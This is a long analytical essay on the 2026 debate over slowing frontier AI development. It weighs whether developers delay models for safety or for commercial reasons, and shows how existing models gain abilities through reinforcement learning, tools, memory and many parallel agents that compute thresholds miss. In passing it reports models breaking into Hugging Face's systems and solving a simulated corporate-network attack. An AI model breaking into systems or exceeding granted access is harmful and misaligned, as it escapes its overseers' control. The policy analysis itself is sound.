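Yoshua Bengio's October piece, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, conflicts with the race to the top, which relies on drawing safety-minded people to the most careful company. As with pauses, the result of leaving depends on whether enough people act at once. If many left together, the companies would lose skills they need and perhaps some public trust. If only a few left, the remaining staff would on average care less about safety, and the companies would probably not slow down.

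Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Such a pause would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting ahead. His remaining objections would be that it delays AI's benefits and that companies can build AI safely, a belief he largely doesn't argue for.

### The case against slowing down at all

Other people think even Amodei asks for too much, and one of their best arguments draws on his own views. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a slowdown would mean that other families also lose someone to a disease shortly before it becomes curable.

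About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 6 million lives, more than almost any accident or war. Supporters of a slowdown would reply that about 8 billion people are now alive, so a year's delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by

$$\frac{6\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = 0.075\%.$$

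Many safety researchers think a well-used year would reduce it by far more than this. But their estimates are guesses about an event that has never happened, and they depend on companies using the year well. Someone who doubts both the estimates and the companies can reasonably give more weight to patients who will certainly die. Delay would do less harm if existing models could do much of the medical work, or if clinical trials took up most of the time anyway.

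A slowdown also gives somebody the power to enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam objected to giving officials a "kill switch" in response to Amodei's proposed waiting period, and his objection applies more strongly to the whole plan. Under the second principle, regulators could block a company from using its own model internally, even for research that customers never see. An agency could use such powers as abruptly as the government acted against Fable in June, or use them to punish a company the president disliked or protect one he favoured. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also worries that large companies would end up writing the rules.

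This objection is even stronger against a binding halt. To enforce one for many years, governments would have to track chips around the world and forbid some kinds of scientific research. They might keep those powers after the danger had passed, or use the inspections to spy on each other. Supporters of a treaty have to show that the risk of such abuse is smaller than the risk they want to prevent. The comparison is difficult because people have much more experience of governments abusing their powers than of AI escaping control.

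Opponents of new regulation sometimes propose relying on liability, so that developers pay for the harm they cause and decide for themselves how fast to go. This avoids giving an agency a veto and costs careful companies very little. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is not enough. A developer can't pay more than it is worth. Even a company worth a trillion dollars would have too little reason to prevent a disaster that cost ten trillion, and nobody could collect damages after one that killed everyone.

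## Whether safety is the real reason

When a developer says it is delaying a model for safety, outsiders usually cannot check whether that is the real reason. The company may also lack the chips to train the model or have found it too expensive to run, and safety is a more flattering explanation than either. Some critics accept that the dangers are real but think companies talk about them to win customers, shape the law or protect a lead over competitors.

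### Ordinary reasons to hold back a model

Five commercial and technical problems can lead a developer to postpone or withhold a model. Each would probably come with other signs.

| Reason | What outsiders would probably see |
|---|---|
| Too few chips | Usage limits and staggered launches, with the model arriving once new data centres open |
| High serving costs | A very high price, then withdrawal when a cheaper model does similar work |
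| Disappointing results | Missed internal deadlines, few published test scores, a reorganised team |
| Fear of copying | Heavy internal use, hidden reasoning, bans on accounts that collect outputs in bulk |
| Better returns from post-training | Long gaps between new pretrained models while products keep improving |

OpenAI limited access to GPT-4.5 and later withdrew it from its developer service for practical reasons, without citing safety. When it released the model in February 2025, as its largest so far, Sam Altman said the company had run out of chips and would have to give subscribers access in stages. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, and OpenAI warned them from the start that it might not keep selling them the model. In April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the developer service in July, because the new GPT-4.1 did as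 well or better on many tasks, responded faster and cost much less, at $8 per million tokens of output.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the best-known case of a model apparently delayed by disappointing results. Meta previewed the model, which had nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 and said it was still in training. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had moved the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and some staff doubted that it was worth releasing. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that leaders of a new AI team had discussed abandoning it. The public learned the likely reason for the delay from leaks. If Meta had said in May that it was delaying Behemoth for further safety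 work, outsiders would have had trouble disproving it.

Fear of copying is harder to separate from safety. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek doing this. Keeping a model in-house, or limiting it to vetted partners, protects against both distillation and misuse. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs told Fortune (2026) that he shared Anthropic's worries about misuse of Mythos, but that safety might not have been the company's only concern.

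A developer may delay a larger model because it gains more from post-training, and the delay can then look like restraint. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, for example, OpenAI could have promised not to pretrain a much stronger model without losing much.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's delay

Disappointing results probably don't explain the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November, since the company hadn't yet pretrained the model, though small preliminary experiments could have gone badly. A chip shortage is more plausible. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that Anthropic can't sell more AI than it has the computing capacity to run, so it could earn money from customers with chips it doesn't use for a large training run. But there is no evidence that a shortage caused the delay.

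Fear of copying certainly played some part, because Anthropic said so. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the October prospectus mentioned theft of both intellectual property and the model's weights. A thief could run the stolen weights without any safeguards, and a competitor could use them to save years of work, so securing the weights protects both the public and the business. In November Amodei gave alignment as a second purpose, which has less obvious commercial value, although customers do dislike models that ignore their instructions.

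### Warnings as advertising

When a developer warns that a model is dangerous, it also tells customers that the model is powerful. OpenAI's critics made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019. The blog Rentier Digital made it in June 2026 about the figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, writing that "the warning and the product catalog are the same document". One observer told Fortune that restricting Mythos had also appealed to companies' chief security officers, an important group of buyers.

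In September, warnings about human extinction from the researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger drew a similar response. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that their posts had shocked her, but that some of this might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. Dagens PS reported her remarks in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Marketing seems an unlikely motive for Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

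If Anthropic used fear to attract investors, its prospectus would be the natural place to do so. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of a draft, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX. But Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Investors can sue if a company leaves out a serious one, which gives companies a legal reason to do this. Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint about the public version. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down how much it would pay for safety.

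Anthropic sounds more alarmed in its essays than in the document it wrote for investors, which counts against the idea that it uses fear to sell shares. The difference fits better with a company that believes its warnings but doesn't want to frighten shareholders, or with one that aims the warnings at lawmakers.

### Rules that burden newcomers

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, thought the warnings were aimed at lawmakers. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests, for example by writing rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Reed Albergotti reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and disagreed with it. He judged from long experience of corporate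 spin that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern, and said the accusation was convenient for people who wanted AI to move faster. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies". Alberto quotes the passage in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Tech Trenches applies the charge to the November proposals, arguing that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with far less money. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam making much the same point about established companies and their "armies of lawyers".

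How much a safety rule burdens newcomers depends on the rule. Anyone who trains a frontier model already spends so much on chips that evaluators' salaries would add little to the total. Waiting for a regulator to approve a release would hurt a newcomer more, because it may have nothing else to sell in the meantime. But Amodei's proposed law would exempt every developer well behind the frontier, which includes most newcomers. It would also leave states free to pass stricter rules and victims free to sue, provisions a company would be unlikely to request if it wanted the law to shelter it.

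The bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately is better evidence of self-interest, though of a different kind. It would let a court halt a model only if the Commerce Department showed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Rules that weak would put little burden on any developer, including newcomers. If the draft reflects what Anthropic wanted in October, the company was trying to keep regulation light for itself, and critics are wrong to accuse it of seeking heavy rules.

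### A slowdown that suits the leader

A pause would also preserve the companies' existing ranking. AI Productivity argued in June that a pause would mainly benefit the developer closest to the frontier, and that Anthropic was very close.

A freeze would protect the leading developer. If one developer scores 100 on a capability measure and another scores 90, stopping both keeps the leader ten points ahead for as long as the freeze lasts. A capability threshold has the opposite effect. With a limit of 105, the leader reaches it first and has to wait until its safeguards are good enough, while the follower can close the gap. Amodei asks for thresholds and opposes a freeze, so his plan as written doesn't protect the leader in this way. A delay that only Anthropic observes lets its competitors gain on it.

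Anthropic's lead is also less secure than those making the charge assume. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led for long, and open models are about four months behind on average. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. It needs its revenue to keep growing quickly to cover those bills, and a long industry-wide slowdown would make them harder to pay.

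### The share listing

Critics find the timing suspicious. The table shows the main dates, including the confidential draft prospectus that Anthropic announced in June. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the dates of both filings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files a draft prospectus |
| 4 June | It publishes *When AI builds itself* |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
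| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | It publishes the prospectus, which discloses the training delay |
| 9 November | It releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares begin trading, after a sale that raised $81 billion |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes Part 2 and announces the delay |

Tech Trenches observes that every warning this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, while conceding that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic has so many such events. It had at least seven between June and November. If a company has 12 a year, evenly spread, then

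$$\frac{12 \times 21}{365} \approx 69\%$$

of all days fall within ten days of one. An essay published on a random date would probably look suspicious too.

The September essay was also badly timed if the aim was to raise the share price. AI shares fell sharply afterwards, Dagens PS reports, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* described speculation that the banks might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Anthropic already had its $81 billion when the second essay appeared. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to the Associated Press, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forced many funds to buy it. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay.

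On 12 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times points out that OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year. As with his 2023 statement that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, Altman presented holding back as caution when the company may not have been able to go ahead anyway.

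Anthropic's statement to investors about its pace matters more than the dates. Mowshowitz quotes the prospectus as saying that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This could be a routine disclaimer, meant to stop shareholders from treating an essay as a schedule and suing when the company departed from it. Anthropic disclosed the training delay in the same prospectus, so the statement doesn't rule out slowing down. But it does confirm that the September essay didn't commit Anthropic to any slowdown of its own. Mowshowitz concludes from the whole document that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the rest of the industry did too.

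The business plan in the prospectus also conflicts with the essays. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models, and that no company can stay at the frontier without steady, overlapping releases. Mowshowitz reads the plan as centered on having AI improve AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic offered an explanation when it released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, writing that pacing was mainly about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon, and not about the models available then. This is consistent with Amodei's concern about self-improvement, but it makes his call to slow down much narrower than the headlines suggested.

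### What restraint has cost

Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, most visibly by withholding Mythos. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

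A rough calculation gives an idea of what the November delay might cost. Anthropic earned about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or

$$16.8 \times \frac{6}{13} \approx 7.8$$

billion dollars in six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 to 25%, launching it six weeks later would cost roughly $0.8 to $1.9 billion in sales. The percentages are guesses, and the true cost would be higher if customers left for a rival and never came back. That is a real danger for a company that, according to TechCentral.ie, took more than 80% of its revenue last quarter from models less than six months old. Even so, Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It can afford this delay easily.

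How Anthropic divides its computing power is another clue to its priorities. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That figure understates the effort, because some safety work needs few chips and the company has since moved many staff to safety. But 6% is still low for a company that says capabilities are advancing too fast for safety to keep up.

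OpenAI can point to the pretraining scores it published in November. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Mowshowitz accepts that publishing them had a real downside for OpenAI. But the policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that the scores can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. The scores also show OpenAI's models improving steeply, which could help its reputation.

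None of this settles whether the case for slowing down is right, because a company can profit from a true warning. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face's systems, and that evidence would be just as strong even if Amodei had written about it purely to sell shares. Motive matters when the public has to rely on the company's word, for instance about the redacted parts of METR's report or whether Anthropic's alignment work is going well. Someone who distrusts the company has reason to discount those claims but can still accept the ones that don't depend on its word.

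### How to tell the explanations apart

Cheap restraint tells outsiders little, because a company that cares only about its image would practise it too. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer cares mainly about safety or mainly about image. If 80% of safety-minded companies and 60% of image-minded ones would announce a short, affordable delay, then seeing one raises the probability of the safety motive from 50% to

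$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.6} \approx 57\%.$$

If half of safety-minded companies but only 5% of others would accept a delay that lost them the lead, then seeing a company accept one would raise the probability that it is safety-minded from 50% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, a delay that loses the lead would be stronger evidence of safety-mindedness than one that doesn't.

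Anthropic's record under this kind of pressure is mixed. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it promised in 2023 to pause if safety fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when pausing would have cost far more. A June essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, rejects the charge of hypocrisy and argues that Anthropic had suffered real and continuing harm that spring for one of its safety positions. The essay asks instead who at a public company keeps the power to stop work on the next model, and whether anyone outside would notice if they used it.

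Anthropic's founders keep voting control through a special class of stock they share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force them to slow down, or to speed up after a bad quarter.

If developers published their conditions in advance, it would be easier to tell whether safety is the real reason for a delay. OpenAI's August pause is fairly convincing because the company had published the "Critical" threshold for hacking before it had a model that might reach that level. Anthropic has said what it is working on until January but not what result would let training begin. It could still publish a list of conditions, such as surviving a set number of days of attack by outside security experts, so that others could see whether it met them.

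Outside evaluators could test the commercial explanations if they had access to old schedules, chip reservations and the results of small preliminary runs. These records could show whether Anthropic had planned to start in November, whether it had the hardware, and whether the early results were good. The same kinds of records would have exposed any false claim that Behemoth was delayed for safety reasons.

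If a rival releases a clearly better model in January, Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to start training at once. If it instead waits another month because it has missed a security target it published beforehand, and METR confirms that the chips were ready, a business motive for the delay would be hard to find.

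## How existing models gain abilities without a larger successor

Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January. While it waits, it and its customers can keep improving the models it already has. Some critics conclude that much of the danger would keep growing even under a freeze on larger models. Altman made a similar point in 2023, when he complained that the pause letter left out what OpenAI was building on GPT-4. Whether the critics are right depends on how much a developer can still improve a model it has already pretrained.

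### Improving a model without pretraining it again

Suppose a newly pretrained model solves one kind of problem in 2 of every 100 attempts. Its developer can raise that figure in several ways.

One way to improve an existing model is reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly tries problems it rarely solves, and training strengthens whatever led to the few correct attempts. After enough rounds, the model may solve most such problems on the first attempt. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and much of hacking.

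Developers can also improve an existing model's abilities by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it. Each step it writes down becomes part of the text it works from, so it can work through problems too long to solve in one go and correct some of its mistakes. This takes more computing power per answer but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Tools make up for a model's weaknesses. A calculator gives exact arithmetic, a browser supplies facts missing from the training data, and a code editor lets the model run a program, see what fails and try again. Memory usually means notes or summaries that the surrounding software adds back to the input so that the model can keep track of a job that lasts for hours.

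Many copies of the model can also work at once, on separate parts of a job or on the same problem. If 100 copies each had a 2% chance of solving it, and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. The developer also needs a way to pick out the right answer from about 98 wrong ones, which is again easier for problems that a program can check.

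A developer can then collect the best answers the model produces with this help and train it to give similar answers without the help. The next round starts from the improved model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare these methods, because one may improve arithmetic while another improves web searches. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on a common scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute $C$, and some later method raises its score on a test. If the developer would have needed an amount $C'$ to reach the same score through pretraining alone, then

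$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the method helped as much, on that test, as training with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues take one example from a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems. Researchers took a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters and trained a copy of it as a "verifier", which estimates whether a proposed solution is correct. The original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, the verifier rated them, and the highest-rated one became the answer. With the verifier, the small model did better than a 175-billion-parameter version that the researchers had trained to answer directly. OpenAI had pretrained both models on 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute differed only because of their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, so the gain from the verifier was equivalent to increasing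 pretraining compute by a factor of more than 26.

Training the verifier took very little compute. The training data consisted of 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens a solution, or 150 million tokens in total. That is 0.05% of the number used in pretraining. But each answer now took 200 times as much compute as a single attempt, because the model generated 100 solutions and the verifier rated each one.

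The compute needed to run the model that way would eventually cancel out the saving. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token and using a model takes roughly 2, so the large model would have used less compute overall after about 650 million questions. A company with millions of customers could reach that number, but someone solving a few thousand hard problems won't. The table gives the results for this method and four others.

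| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that explores and compares many courses of action | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
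| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent a method tend to test it where it does well, and a large gain can mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test. Step-by-step reasoning helped less when they checked it on newer models. The model with tools did no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. A model trained with 20 times the compute would be better at almost everything,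 so a method that matches it on one test improves a model much less overall. They also expect diminishing returns when developers combine several methods.

The 2023 figures show that these methods could produce large improvements at a cost people without a frontier developer's budget could afford. Developers have since built most of the methods into their products, so the figures don't show how much improvement is left.

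### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's models are a much larger example. Mowshowitz noticed that their log-perplexity stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Over that period, the company went from a chatbot that usually answered immediately to models that reason at length and carry out long tasks as agents. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning drastically increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity.

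This resembles a natural experiment in freezing pretraining, except that OpenAI kept pretraining new models. These predicted the company's code about as well as GPT-4 did but sold for much less, with GPT-5.2 priced at $14 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for GPT-4 at launch. Prices don't directly show what a model costs to run, but lower running costs make long reasoning and heavy reinforcement learning more affordable. Some of the progress that people credit to post-training therefore probably depended on better pretraining that the score didn't measure. Abilities can rise greatly while the pretraining score stays flat, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI could have turned GPT-4 itself into GPT-5.2.

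### The same model with a better memory

Tests that change only the software around a model give a cleaner comparison. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

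In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its other setup uses memory features that a developer offers for its own models. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier trial of the same features. The table combines that trial's results with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the GPT-6.2 Astra scores that Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize.

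| Model | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest reasoning setting) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Both scores in each row come from the same model, so neither pretraining nor post-training can explain the difference. But the memory features mostly removed a handicap imposed by the official setup. OpenAI had trained Sol to build on its earlier reasoning, and sells it that way. The official setup at the time of OpenAI's trial discarded this reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific features to compare models fairly.

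That is a good reason to rank models in the standard setup. The higher score matters more for judging danger because the setup that produced it is closer to how customers use the model. A safety tester who relied on the standard setup would have missed about two-thirds of what Sol could do on the public games.

The memory features also cut the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting from $26,098 to $17,332. With these features, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Extra reasoning helped more in the standard setup, where the software repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning and the score rose from 17.5% on the low setting to 62.7% on the highest.

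The new model made an even bigger difference than the software. In the standard setup, the official score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. This increase doesn't show how much pretraining contributed, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

In one robotics test, new software gave an existing model abilities it had lacked. The group Robocurve had GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 Astra direct robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, then gave the same model new controls that let it change speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the model went from 5 successes in 10 attempts to 10 in 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but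 the savings in time and money are too large to dismiss. Robocurve developed the new controls with OpenAI's Codex, so an existing AI product helped another existing model do more.

Small teams can make such improvements too. Tufa Labs won an early ARC-AGI-3 prize with a small open-source model that plays each game by writing and running code, according to ARC Prize (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it later won the full competition with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, since the competition used its own games and rules. A freeze on frontier pretraining would not have stopped Tufa Labs, and the team also had to publish its solution.

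### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is a dramatic example of many copies working together. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent working nonstop. A computer has checked the proof.

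Using many agents clearly helped, since a single agent would have taken far longer to do as much work. But the result doesn't show how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the strength of the model. OpenAI could test this by giving the same problem to one agent for much longer, or to 10,000 copies of an older model. Credit for the ideas is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the search succeeded partly because of ideas that people supplied.

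Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because a proof checker can reject thousands of bad attempts with little computation. Hacking shares some of this advantage, since an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the software. Running a company or a biology laboratory gives slower and less reliable feedback. A freeze on pretraining would therefore probably protect less against hacking than against dangers that are harder to practise.

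### What limits on training compute miss

Toby Ord worked out what this means for regulation when OpenAI's first reasoning models were still new. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for exchanging compute used in training for compute used when the model answers. If a developer trains a model with $C$ operations and then spends $k$ times as much compute on each answer, the model performs about as well as one trained with

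$$C\times k^{0.7}$$

operations. With $C=10^{24}$ and $k=10{,}000$, this gives about $6\times10^{26}$, which Ord rounds to $10^{27}$. A law that applied only above $10^{26}$ operations of training would miss the model by a factor of 100, though it could perform like one that the law was meant to cover. Lawmakers can count the compute used in reinforcement learning as well, but this still leaves out whatever customers use later.

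The exponent of 0.7 is a rough average that doesn't hold for every task or scale. More reasoning helps most with long, methodical work and with problems whose answers are easy to check. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, and raising that limit takes research. OpenAI raised it substantially with o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

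Ord also points out that abilities gained this way are expensive to use. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first AI to match people at some job might cost more than they do, which would give researchers time to study it before it spread. Thieves would gain less from stealing a model because they would still have to pay for the compute it needs to reason at length. A freeze that left only this kind of progress would have some value, since fewer people could afford the new abilities. It would be less effective against a government or criminal group with a large budget and a few important targets.

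Ord was writing when pretraining seemed to have stalled. It has since sped up again at OpenAI, so a limit on pretraining would hold back more progress in late 2026 than it would have in early 2025.

### Do later methods create abilities or draw them out?

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. In this view, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI's later reasoning models brought out that ability more fully. If so, a freeze on pretraining would limit the danger, because developers would eventually run out of abilities to bring out in their existing models.

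His best evidence is the run of mathematical breakthroughs that began with the model at about 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and improvements in post-training and reasoning during that time had not been enough to produce them. But that model may also have had better post-training, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar jump in performance on its hardest simulated attack on a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the two Astra models more access at the start than the testers intended. The result suggests that some tasks need a new model, but the new models again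 differed from Sol in more than pretraining.

Davidson and colleagues also noticed that many later methods worked well only on large models, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools at all. This fits Pachocki's view, and would make sense if the methods depended on abilities that larger models had picked up in pretraining. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave other reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning could replace pretraining. He wrote that developers were paying experts to build exercises for one skill after another, such as using a browser or a spreadsheet, and that there was no reliable public trend for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining.

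AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, is the best counterexample to the claim that later training merely draws out what a model already knows. It began with random parameters and had no pretraining on human games. In each round, a search program used the model's guesses to look many moves ahead, and DeepMind then trained the model to predict the stronger moves that the search had found. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it played at about the level of a human professional even without looking ahead.

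Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes this training unusually easy. Ord is not sure the same process would work for language models, where it might stop helping after a few rounds or work only in mathematics and coding. If it did work broadly, a developer could rapidly improve a model it already had, perhaps without outsiders noticing. The dispute about a freeze therefore depends largely on how much this kind of training can improve a model when success can't be judged perfectly.

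A developer that has kept its old pretrained models could test the two views. It could give the same reinforcement learning, tools and reasoning time to an older model with a log-perplexity of 0.91 and a newer one with 0.76. If Pachocki is right, the older model should improve for a while and then level off well below the newer one. If later methods can create new abilities, the gap between the models should keep shrinking as training continues.

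Researchers could also test for the ability before post-training begins, by giving the pretrained model 10,000 attempts at a hard problem. A few correct answers would suggest that reinforcement learning later made an existing ability reliable. If there were none, yet the finished model solved the problem almost every time, the training had probably added something. The line between adding an ability and making one reliable depends partly on how many attempts are practical, because an ability that appears once in a billion attempts is useless until training makes it more common.

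### Could one limit cover both kinds of progress?

Pachocki's proposed limit would combine perplexity with other measurements, so it could in principle cover both new and existing models. A developer would use perplexity to decide when to stop pretraining stronger models, and tests of the complete system, with its tools and memory, to decide when to stop improving or selling the models it already had.

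The tests would have to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best available methods, treating the result as the least it could do, and requiring safeguards well before that result reaches a dangerous level. It is hard to decide how large that margin should be. If later methods could improve a model as much as 20 times more training compute would, a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to $5\times10^{24}$. The lower threshold would cover many more developers, most of whose models would never become dangerous. Nobody can predict the gains accurately either, a problem that led Anthropic to drop its own fixed margin in 2024.

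Ord considers a two-part compute threshold that would cover every model above $10^{26}$ operations, and smaller ones above perhaps $10^{24}$ if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the model in the earlier example, but developers and regulators would have to argue about what counts as such training. A limit that depended on how people use a model would be even harder to apply, because inspecting the model once would no longer be enough.

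*Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes that training-compute thresholds help decide which models to examine but aren't enough on their own to regulate AI. It sorts possible controls on model use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to being practical.

A limit on the size of individual jobs that was strict enough to catch the Navier–Stokes job would also catch a lot of ordinary work by large customers. If each of the 10,000 agents wrote 100 tokens a second, and the model used a trillion parameters for each token, they would have used about $6\times10^{23}$ operations in 88 hours, less than 1% of a $10^{26}$-operation training run. The agents' speed and the model's size are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the text the agents read, but the problem remains even if the estimate is ten times too low.

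Regulators could ask developers to report such jobs instead of forbidding them. A company that runs the model on its own computers can see when one customer starts thousands of agents, and it can retest the model whenever it adds a tool. None of this works for open-weight models such as GLM-5.3. People who have downloaded one can give it better tools and more training in private, and a limit adopted later won't affect their copies.

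## Objections to building applications on frontier models

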